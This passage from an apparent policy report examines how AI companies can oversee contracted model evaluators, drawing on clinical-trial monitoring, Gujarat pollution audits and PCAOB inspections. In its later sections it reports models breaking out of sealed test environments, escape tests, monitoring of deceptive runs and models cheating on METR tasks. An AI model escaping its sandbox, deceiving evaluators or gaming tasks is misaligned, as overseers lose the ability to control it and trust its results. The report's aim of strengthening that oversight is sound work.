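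The visits cost about $2 million, 39% of it for travel. They found roughly 55 more participants with violations than the rate at unvisited sites would predict, at about $37,000 each. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to the trial. That judgement is reasonable for START, where the most common consent problem was a missing signature page, follow-up identified nobody who had not properly consented, and there was no fraud. But a sponsor of a riskier trial might willingly pay $37,000 to find a patient who should not be receiving the drug.

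### Choosing sites by their metrics: TEMPER

Sponsors can also save money by visiting only the sites whose figures look worrying. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) tested this way of choosing sites in three British cancer trials. Staff scored each site on triggers such as overdue forms, slow replies to queries and departures from the protocol. They paired each of 42 visits to high-scoring sites with a visit to a low-scoring site that had a similar number of patients and had been recruiting for about as long.

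Monitors found at least one new major or critical problem on 88% of the triggered visits and 81% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even apparently good sites usually had at least one such problem, so the measure left little room for a difference. Many of these problems concerned re-consent, when patients sign again after a change such as new information on side effects. A committee that did not know which visits were triggered had recommended a second analysis that excluded re-consent problems. In that analysis the figures were 86% and 60%, a clear difference, but most of the sites that the metrics had not flagged still had a major or critical problem.

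Few of the individual metrics were useful. Slow replies to queries, protocol deviations and staff's general concerns about a site were modestly associated with problems. The rate at which sites returned their forms, a common trigger, had no clear value. Who did the work may have mattered more. Excluding re-consent problems, monitors found serious problems on 48% of visits where the research nurse handled six kinds of trial task, compared with 94% where the nurse handled four. Stenning and colleagues take this as a sign that a capable, experienced nurse is important. They looked at many possible predictors, so the finding needs confirming, but an AI company could easily ask who on a contractor's staff did each part of an evaluation.

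Statistical checks worked better in a smaller study that Klatte describes. Monitors found major problems at 11 of the 12 sites flagged by central statistical checks, but at only two of nine sites that had low scores on those checks and that local coordinators considered potentially problematic. This suggests that good statistical checks can identify problem sites better than staff's suspicions can, though 21 sites in one trial are not much evidence.

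A study's formal risk level may also be a poor guide to where errors are. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 Swiss studies and found that those rated high-risk had fewer problems, despite more frequent monitoring visits. Their teams had probably planned more carefully because regulators were watching. An AI company's contractor may likewise take great care with a biological weapons test and make its mistakes in a routine one.

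### What source data verification changes

Researchers have also gone back to finished trials, verified the data and recalculated the results. I-SPY COVID, a trial of 1,111 severely ill patients, had used daily checklists and central monitoring in place of source data verification. According to *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, staff later verified data for 333 patients. They changed 1,234 of 340,532 data fields, or 0.36%, and added two adverse events. These changes did not alter any of the trial's conclusions. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about $4,900 per changed field.

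ICON6 tested the drug cediranib in women whose ovarian cancer had returned. AstraZeneca was considering using the trial to apply for approval and required extra checks because there had been relatively little on-site monitoring (Embleton, Clark and colleagues, *Impact of retrospective data verification on the results of the academic-led ICON6*, 2015). The checks added two cases of cancer progression to the 251 events already recorded. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that the estimated rate of progression or death among patients on the drug was 57% of the comparison group's rate both before and after the checks.

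The estimate changed more when independent reviewers reread the scans without knowing which treatment patients had received. It rose to 64%, so the drug looked somewhat less effective. The reviewers covered slightly fewer patients and the change was well within the margin of error, but it suggests that sponsors may learn more from repeating a judgement than from checking that it was copied correctly. This favours blind rescoring of an AI contractor's transcripts over confirming that its scores add up to the reported total.

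*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared a trial's results with and without full verification. According to Klatte's summary, verification had little impact on the results because errors in the main outcome did not differ systematically between treatment groups.

Checking less does not always save money. In a French study, monitors verified the same patients' data twice, once in full and once for key items only. The shorter check left errors in 1.47% of all data and 0.78% of key data, assuming the full check was correct. It saved 177 hours of monitoring, but data managers resolved 587 more queries, and the total cost was about €3,100 higher.

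Even full source data verification (SDV) may miss errors, and nobody knows how many. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a literature review, found no absolute measure of SDV's accuracy and warns against reducing SDV without knowing how many critical errors would go undetected. This concern is fair, but it applies equally to keeping SDV, because a sponsor that doesn't know the detection rate can't tell what its spending achieves.

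### The Cochrane review and the 2025 guideline

Klatte and colleagues found only eight prospective studies of trial monitoring in a 2021 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* reports the results and how certain the reviewers were of them.

| Comparison | Result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based or extensive on-site monitoring | No clear difference in major errors (risk ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.81 to 1.33) | Moderate |
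| Triggered or untriggered visits | Triggered visits may find problems more often (risk ratio 1.83, 0.51 to 6.55) | Low |
| Annual visits or none, with central and local checks in both groups | Visits found a few more violations | Moderate in the abstract, low or very low in the plain-language summary |
| Full or reduced source data verification | Little difference in the data | Low or very low |
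| Opening visits to every site or only on request | No clear difference in recruitment or follow-up | Very low |

The first result combines ADAMON and OPTIMON. The reviewers say they are moderately certain that risk-based monitoring is not inferior. This seems slightly too strong, because the interval includes an increase of a third in patients with major errors, and the reviewers acknowledge in the full review that formally demonstrating non-inferiority would take more studies. The last comparison is the closest to inspecting an AI evaluation environment before the first run, but it provided no data on errors. The reviewers' search ended in March 2021, and Cochrane's website still carried the 2021 version in June 2026.

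Regulators have moved in the same direction as the review. The 1996 version of ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice, stated that trials generally needed on-site monitoring. A 2016 revision encouraged sponsors to match monitoring to risk. The third revision, adopted on 6 January 2025 and in force from 23 July, goes further towards central monitoring in proportion to each trial's nature and complexity, according to Efor's *Risk-Based Monitoring and the impact of ICH E6 (R3) on clinical trials*. The guideline adds no new evidence that this approach works.

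### How far this applies to AI evaluation

AI companies face the same measurement problem. A company that starts reading twice as many transcripts should expect to find more mistakes, even if its contractor is improving. To tell whether the work has improved, the company has to draw the same number of transcripts from before and after the change and give them to readers who don't know which period they come from.

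ADAMON's evidence on sampling also applies to AI evaluations when errors are common, since monitors who checked some patients found problems at the same rate as those who checked nearly all. Finding rare errors requires much larger samples or a good filter, as the arithmetic for reading transcripts showed. The finding that bad rules cause many errors is probably relevant too, since the misnamed file in the government institutes' hacking task would have caused failures however many transcripts anyone read afterwards.

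A clinical trial has a fixed protocol that states what should happen to each patient and when, so an auditor can count departures from it. Some AI evaluations, such as a standard set of hacking tasks, come close to this. But an open-ended search for deception has no list of correct steps to check the contractor's work against.

Trials also have many similar sites. Central monitoring works partly by noticing that one hospital's figures differ from the rest, which an AI company with two or three contractors on different tasks can't do. Having so few contractors also makes experiments difficult. ADAMON assigned whole sites to each kind of monitoring because monitors retrain staff, which affects all of a site's patients. A company that closely oversaw half of one contractor's engagements would have the same problem, since the staff would apply what they learned to the other half.

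Of the trials' findings, the stability of treatment effects applies least to AI evaluation. A trial compares two groups, and errors that affect both equally tend to leave the comparison intact. If a contractor notices only half of all deceptive runs, a model that deceives in 10% of runs will appear to do so in 5%, and one that deceives in 4% will appear to do so in 2%. The contractor would still correctly report that the first model deceives two and a half times as often as the second. But an AI company deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know the rate itself, and the reported rate would be half the true one.

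Cost is a weaker argument for light oversight in AI than in clinical trials. Trial monitors had to travel to see hospital records, whereas an AI company often already holds the transcripts or can ask for a copy. It can therefore examine individual cases more cheaply than a trial sponsor can, though it still has to pay people who understand them.

None of the four studies compared central checks with no checks, or metrics alone with the review of individual records. Even at START's unvisited sites, staff checked their data against medical records twice a year. ADAMON also excluded high-risk trials, because their risk-adapted plan was almost as extensive as full monitoring. Hacking tests on models without their usual safeguards would probably count as high-risk too.

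## Evidence from financial audit and government inspection

The clinical studies changed how often monitors checked a hospital's work, but not who hired the hospital or what it earned by being careful. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed all three at once for the auditors who measure factory pollution, and could check the auditors' readings by remeasuring the same chimneys and drains. Closer oversight had a much larger effect there than in the clinical studies.

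### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Highly polluting factories in Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year. Under the system in force since 1996, the factory chose and paid its audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

The regulator considered the audit reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review, even though the rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000.

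*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in Gujarat, India. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new audit system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
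| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them unannounced, typically ten days later |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Auditors knew a check was possible but not when. If the colleges picked visits independently, an auditor who made 15 visits had a better than 95% chance of having at least one repeated.

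Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories in the usual system, without warning the auditors or using the results to set their pay. The researchers could therefore check both groups against the same measure, so they would not find more errors in one group simply because they had looked harder there.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, with most readings just below it. When the colleges measured again, 59% of readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

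Auditors still reported some false readings under the new system. For suspended particles, 39% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system than when they worked under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest firms. This matters to an AI company that relies on a contractor's reputation, because the same contractor may work differently under different terms.

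### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. J-PAL, the research centre that supported the work, says in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, that emissions of air and water pollutants fell by 28%. That single figure does not show how weak the result for air was.

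The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, since the factories had records of breaking the rules and their other samples were also high.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. A more accurate evaluation of an AI model may likewise change little if the company would release the model whatever the result.

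### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of each part of the new system, because every factory in it got the whole package. The researchers had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, a firm known for leniency would keep attracting business even if its readings were sometimes rechecked. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Without checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the results.

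Two findings give some evidence about the effects of the new system's separate parts. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. Duflo and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the bonus helped, though this assumes that nothing else changed for only one group at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors in the usual system became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their factories.

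The bonus alone probably doesn't explain the auditors' honesty. Taking proper measurements added an estimated 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, but the highest and lowest fees differed by only 17,500 rupees. An auditor that invented its readings and received the lowest fee would still have come out about 8,500 rupees ahead of one that measured properly and received the highest. Auditors may have worried more about losing their certificates or their places in the scheme. If so, a principal's decision about whom to hire next could influence an AI contractor more than a bonus would.

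The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300 per factory, although the cost estimate includes only part of what factories spent on reducing pollution. They also warn that the auditors and the colleges might begin to collude over a longer period.

Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required it nationally. The national rules leave fees to guidelines and the monitoring of auditors to a designated agency. If that monitoring doesn't include repeat measurements, the national system will lack a part of the package that the researchers considered important.

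Random assignment would also be difficult in AI evaluation. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing much the same work in the first year, but an AI company may find only two or three contractors able to test a model's knowledge of biology. Repeating measurements is easier to adopt, at least for tests with a clear result, such as whether a model found a hidden password.

### More inspections of the same kind of factory

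At about the same time, the researchers tested whether the regulator could reduce pollution by inspecting factories more often, in an experiment described in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting factories to extra inspections and the other 479 to the usual number. Factories in the first group received at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose which of them received the extra visits.

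*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that adding random inspections more than doubled the total number, but factories complied only slightly more often. The researchers suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong factories. Inspectors found more extreme violators when they chose which factories to visit than when visits were random. When the regulator chose, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits.

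The researchers then built a model of how the regulator chose factories and how the factories responded. In its simulations, inspections of factories the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The experiment did not test this ratio directly, so it holds only if the model is right. The regulator had poor information about which factories were dirty, so better information could have improved its choices further.

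For a principal, this is a good argument against relying only on random samples of a contractor's work.

The first experiment checked the auditors, while the second checked the factories. In AI evaluation, the second corresponds to testing models more often rather than examining the contractor's work more closely, so its disappointing result is weak evidence against overseeing contractors. It does show that doubling the number of inspections can have little effect even when inspectors measure the right thing.

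### How the US audit regulator inspects an audit

The quality of a financial audit is much harder to measure than pollution, where a reading can be repeated within days. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, therefore examines how the auditor reached its opinion. Every year it inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects most others at least once every three years.

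PCAOB inspectors choose which completed audits to review, and the audit firm has no say. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), they picked 71% of the audits they reviewed at the largest firms in 2019 because of their risk and 22% at random. A team that looked at emerging topics across several firms picked the rest.

Inspectors concentrate on the parts of each audit that are complex, significant or often done badly. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If concerns remain, the inspectors put them in writing and the firm can reply. The PCAOB then decides what to include in its public report.

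A deficiency in an audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see only the company's public disclosures and what the auditor kept on file, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. An AI company reviewing a contractor is in a better position, because it has the model and can run the test again.

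The PCAOB, however, publishes criticism of a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to address it satisfactorily within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problem, but outsiders may never learn that it existed. An AI company could offer its contractor similar terms for minor faults, though it would be unwise to extend them to a fault that affected other clients, as Irregular's did.

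Deficiency rates at six large firms ranged from 18% to 86% in PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (September 2026) raised the concern that recent results might look better than the audits deserve. As with the nursing homes, a lower rate may only mean that inspectors are detecting fewer of the deficiencies that exist.

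The regulator is also changing what it inspects. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, argues that "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. Inspectors will look mainly at each firm's quality control system and use individual audits to check whether it works in practice. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission approved changes to the quality control rule the plan depends on, on 2 November 2026.

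This approach makes sense for faults that recur across many audits. But a firm can have a sensible procedure and still do poor work, as Irregular's check of its invented company names showed. The PCAOB will keep a baseline of traditional file reviews. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that in April Logothetis suggested inspectors might review more individual audits, using firms' internal assessments to find the risky ones. It is too early to know whether the new approach will improve audits.

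### Do audits improve after inspections?

Researchers have found some useful comparisons for studying PCAOB inspections, though without random assignment. For years, several governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. The auditors it could inspect issued more going-concern opinions (warnings that a company may not survive) and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits.

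Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) studied the introduction of public audit oversight in the United States, which reached companies at different times depending on their financial year-end, their auditor and the inspection schedule. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once oversight had begun, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

These results are encouraging, but neither study could measure how many errors the auditors missed. More going-concern opinions might indicate better work, yet Aobdia's earlier draft found that inspectors were more likely to fault audits that included such an opinion. Auditors may also report more weaknesses because they expect someone to check, without getting better at telling a real weakness from a harmless one. Investors can trust accounts more because a regulator now exists, even if the audits are no better.

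Still, several different measures moved in the direction one would expect from better auditing, so at least some of the change probably reflects more careful work, though the studies can't show how much.

Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017) also studied inspections of foreign auditors, and measured audit quality by signs of manipulated profits and by how closely share prices followed the accounts. Some of these inspections were joint, meaning that the PCAOB worked with the regulator in the auditor's home country, so both parties were overseers. Comparing these with inspections the PCAOB ran alone can therefore show whether a second regulator with local knowledge helps, but not whether a principal should inspect an evaluation alongside its own contractor.

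### When oversight slows the work

Oversight can also do harm. Calvo, Cui and Serpa (2019) compared US federal projects just above and just below the contract value at which government oversight becomes much closer. These projects should otherwise be similar. The researchers found that oversight increased delays and, to a lesser extent, cost overruns.

Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* by studying a change in the threshold. On 1 October 2010 the government exempted more contracts from many of its checks, such as cost certification and surveillance of production. At the same time, some construction contracts lost a second layer of oversight because their contractors no longer needed a bond from a surety, an insurance company that has to finish the project or compensate the government if the contractor fails.

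The researchers compared newly exempt contracts with those still subject to the checks, before and after the change. They then compared construction with other services to separate the effect of the bonds from the effect of the government's checks.

| Oversight removed | Completion time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Government checks | 7.2% better | 5.3% better |
| Surety bonds | 9% worse | 4.2% worse |
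| Both, in construction | 1.8% worse | 0.6% better |

Government checks appear to do harm mainly when the contracting offices in charge of them are less competent. At the more competent offices, removing the checks had no significant effect. The study measured competence by how well an office's earlier contracts had turned out, so some of these offices may have had easier contracts. Incompetence is still a plausible explanation. In one case from the study, Navy officials accepted a project as complete two years after its original completion date, which cost the contractor millions of dollars.

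The evidence suggests that sureties help mainly by improving the choice of contractor, although they also monitor the work. They examine a company's finances, experience and management before they issue a bond, and they charge more if they think it is likely to fail. A risky contractor then has to bid higher and is less likely to win.

This would be hard to copy in AI evaluation. A surety can usually tell when a contractor has failed to finish a building, but an insurer of AI evaluations would have to know when a contractor had missed a flaw, and the flaw may never be discovered.

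Time and cost are also incomplete measures of a project. If an inspector finds weak concrete and orders the builder to replace it, the project will take longer and cost more, so the inspection would look harmful by these measures. For the same reason, a principal that judged its oversight of an AI contractor by turnaround time would probably decide to stop reading transcripts. The studies are good evidence that oversight adds time and expense, particularly when the overseers lack skill, but they can't show whether it improved the work.

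### Do people work less hard when someone controls them?

Closer oversight might also damage a contractor's goodwill. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this idea in a laboratory game. An agent received 120 points and decided how many to give to a principal, who received two points for each point given. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a small minimum or leave the choice free.

Many agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when they were free to choose. When the minimum was low, principals who left the choice free received more on average. Selfish agents would have given nothing when free to choose and the minimum when not, so imposing it should never have hurt the principal. Many agents apparently took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

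Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the low- and medium-minimum versions of the game four times with new groups of students. They again found that control reduced some agents' generosity, but the effect was mostly small and usually did not outweigh the benefit of the minimum, so the original result is a weak reason to avoid oversight.

The game also differs from checking an evaluator because the principal imposed a minimum but never inspected any work, and the agents did not belong to a profession in which checking is normal. An AI contractor that expects its client to read a sample of transcripts may not be insulted by this. It might reasonably resent a client that dictates how many hours its staff spend on each transcript.

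### Results with and without a known truth

The evidence looks different when sorted by what the researchers could measure.

| Evidence | What researchers could measure | Effect of closer oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's auditors | The auditors' errors, by repeating their readings | Far fewer false reports |
| Gujarat's factories | Pollution | Slightly better compliance |
| Falk and Kosfeld's game | Points given to the principal | Lower with a small minimum, but usually not in repetitions |
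| US federal contracts | Time and cost, but not quality | Slower and more expensive work, except at competent offices |
| PCAOB inspections | Indirect signs of audit quality | Improvement on several of them |

Knowing the truth doesn't guarantee that oversight will work, since the first three results range from a large improvement to possible harm. Gujarat's auditors were the only group whose income depended on how their answers compared with a second measurement. That may explain the large improvement, though the auditors also started from a very low standard. A contractor that already works carefully has less room to improve.

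Where researchers could not check whether evaluators' judgments were correct, the evidence suggests that evaluators respond to oversight, but not that they become more accurate. PCAOB inspectors rely on what the auditor kept on file, so auditors have a reason to keep better records whether or not they think harder about the accounts. An AI contractor that expects its client to read its notes could likewise write a careful justification for every transcript it cleared without reading the transcripts more closely.

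Oversight may also make evaluators more cautious. If a contractor reports more problems once its client starts checking its work, it may be finding more real problems or only raising more false alarms. The client can find out which by investigating the extra reports, provided that someone can establish whether each reported problem is real.

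## Contract terms that allow checking without control of the findings

A principal can investigate a contractor's findings only if the records still exist and the contractor must share them. Both conditions depend mostly on the contract, and each form of oversight needs different terms.

| Form of oversight | Terms it depends on |
|---|---|
| Outcome metrics | A complete list of runs, including abandoned ones, and definitions agreed in advance |
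| Case-level review | Access to full transcripts and network logs, and a retention period long enough for faults to surface |
| Joint inspection | The right to enter the environment before the first run and after every change |
| Parallel re-inspection | The original transcripts, and a record of the configuration behind every run so that the principal can repeat it |
| Planted cases | The contractor's consent to unannounced tests |

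The first known break-in from Irregular's environments happened in January 2026 and became known in August, so a contractor that deleted its logs after six months would have destroyed the evidence. A year seems a sensible minimum for keeping logs. Keeping them longer adds a security risk, since transcripts of hacking or biology tests could be useful to anyone who stole them.

A contractor sometimes has good reason to keep records from the company that hired it, because a company that sees the test questions could train its next model on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions that the company has given some evaluators zero data retention, meaning it doesn't store their questions or the model's answers. Google DeepMind researchers have described a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier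 AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These arrangements protect the test but prevent the company from reading transcripts to judge the contractor's work. The contractor could keep the transcripts and show them to an outside reviewer, or release them once it retires the test.

### A fault discovered three months late

Suppose a contractor carried out 40,000 hacking runs for an AI company in May. In August, while working for another client, its engineers discover that one version of the test environment had an open internet connection.

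An ordinary contract requires the contractor to notify the company only if someone accesses the company's own data or accounts. Nobody did so in this case, so the company may first learn of the fault from the news. The contractor can't say which of the company's runs used the faulty version, because it didn't record this and deleted the network logs after 60 days. The company may still hold the transcripts, as Anthropic did, but it has to search all 40,000 and will probably miss any run that reached the internet without leaving an obvious trace in the transcript.

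A commentary in SC Media proposes contract terms that would require the contractor to keep a dated record of each run, listing the version of the environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and where to find the evidence. The contractor would also have to notify every client whose runs used a seriously faulty configuration, even if the fault came to light in someone else's test. Clients could ask it to check their old runs against that configuration.

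Under these terms, the contractor notifies the company within days. The contractor's records show that 6,000 of the company's runs used the faulty version, and the network logs show that 25 of those contacted outside addresses. The company's staff read all 25, warn any organisation the model attacked, and rule out this fault in the other 34,000 runs.

Even without network logs, the configuration record would help by narrowing the search to the 6,000 affected runs. If three of those runs did harm, reading 1,000 of them at random would give a 42% chance of finding at least one, compared with 7% if the 1,000 were drawn from all 40,000 runs.

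The record is only useful if it describes the environment accurately. An engineer who believes a network is sealed will record it as sealed, so the contractor should record the result of an attempt to connect. The duty to notify should stay narrow, because a client that hears about every minor bug will soon stop reading the notices.

Irregular warned its other clients within days of hearing from Anthropic, but a principal should not count on every contractor doing so. The right to re-examine old work should also cover more than technical faults. Anthropic changed its explanation of the break-ins after rereading transcripts it already had, and a principal may want to reread old transcripts when it learns of a new kind of misbehaviour.

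### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

After the break-ins, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It had already resumed external hacking tests under these practices when it published them on 31 August 2026.

| Requirement | What the partner has to do | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Seal the environment off from everything except the model's own interface, and verify this before every evaluation | Joint inspection if Anthropic takes part, otherwise a self-check |
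| Checks before the engagement | Have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution | Joint inspection if Anthropic takes part, otherwise a self-check |
| Explicit scope | State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt | Not a check in itself, but a standard for the others |
| Live monitoring | Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end any run that goes out of scope | Automated case-level review by the partner |

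The escape test is the most unusual of these requirements, none of which is an outcome metric. The model looks for weaknesses in the configuration of its sealed environment, then tries to break out. The test runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

Anthropic also wants partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If the model then finds that it does have access, it may doubt whether anything else it sees is real. The UK AI Security Institute's incident is a reason to state limits explicitly. Its prompt listed the networks the models could attack and several they could not, but didn't cover how they could use the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

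These practices should prevent many faults of the kind Irregular had. But they leave most of the checking to the partner, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its published text how it will confirm that partners comply. It also doesn't mention retention periods, configuration records or notice of faults found later. Its contracts may cover these, but the published practices alone would not help the company in the example above if a fault occurred despite them. OpenAI's promised review of its own terms also covers when a test must stop and how partners report incidents.

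### When the client is also under examination

When an AI company hires an evaluator for its own model, every term that helps it catch careless work also lets it pressure the evaluator, for example by disputing only the unfavourable findings. A contract can make this harder by fixing in advance how many cases the company will review and requiring it to pick them at random from both favourable and unfavourable results.

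The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything. Evaluators must also keep confidential, among other things, the output of unreleased models, their own work based on those models, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. But the excerpts don't limit its grounds for refusing approval, so an evaluator with an unwelcome finding would have to trust OpenAI to keep to those two purposes.

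One remedy is to restrict the client's comments to method and security. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state what claim the test supports, what the tasks were, which system the evaluator tested, with what budget and tools, and how the evaluator looked for cheating, refusals and broken tasks. A client reviewing the method can ask for any of these details without asking the evaluator to change its conclusion.

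The same document shows why the restriction isn't enough. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete depended on how METR scored cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers discounted successes achieved by cheating. A client could therefore halve or double the main result by disputing the method, without commenting on the conclusion.

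Publishing the client's comments would make such pressure easier to detect. When outside assessors reviewed how OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. A contractor could do the same with its client's comments and publish the list with its report.

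Stronger publication rights also help. Apollo Research's November 2026 terms with OpenAI give it more protection than the 2025 excerpts do, according to thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so readers should at least learn where evidence is missing.

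The other assessors have different terms. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessment team. Readers could not tell from a list of redactions whether OpenAI had used this power to exclude a critic.

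### Contacts between OpenAI's staff and evaluators

Embedded evaluators also learn a lot from employees, so the contract has to specify what employees may tell them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio).

In October 2026, three former members of OpenAI's safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, publicly alleged that the company had fired them on pretexts the week before, to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment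 to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that all three safety researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and it described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their public letter covered. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.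 It also agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

The public statements contain too little detail for an outsider to decide between these accounts. A company has to be able to discipline employees who leak its secrets, and working with an evaluator shouldn't exempt anyone. But employees who can't tell which conversations might get them fired will probably tell evaluators less, whether or not these dismissals were fair.

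The November terms are clearer. Apollo can discuss confidential matters with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can ask for others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

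These rules make it clear to employees what they are allowed to do, but they also make it difficult for anyone to report something embarrassing without the company finding out. A contract could also give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns with the evaluator and bar the company from punishing those who use it in good faith.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over access

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had treated part of one model's training as the whole scope. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards), as well as transcripts, monitors and staff,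 and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

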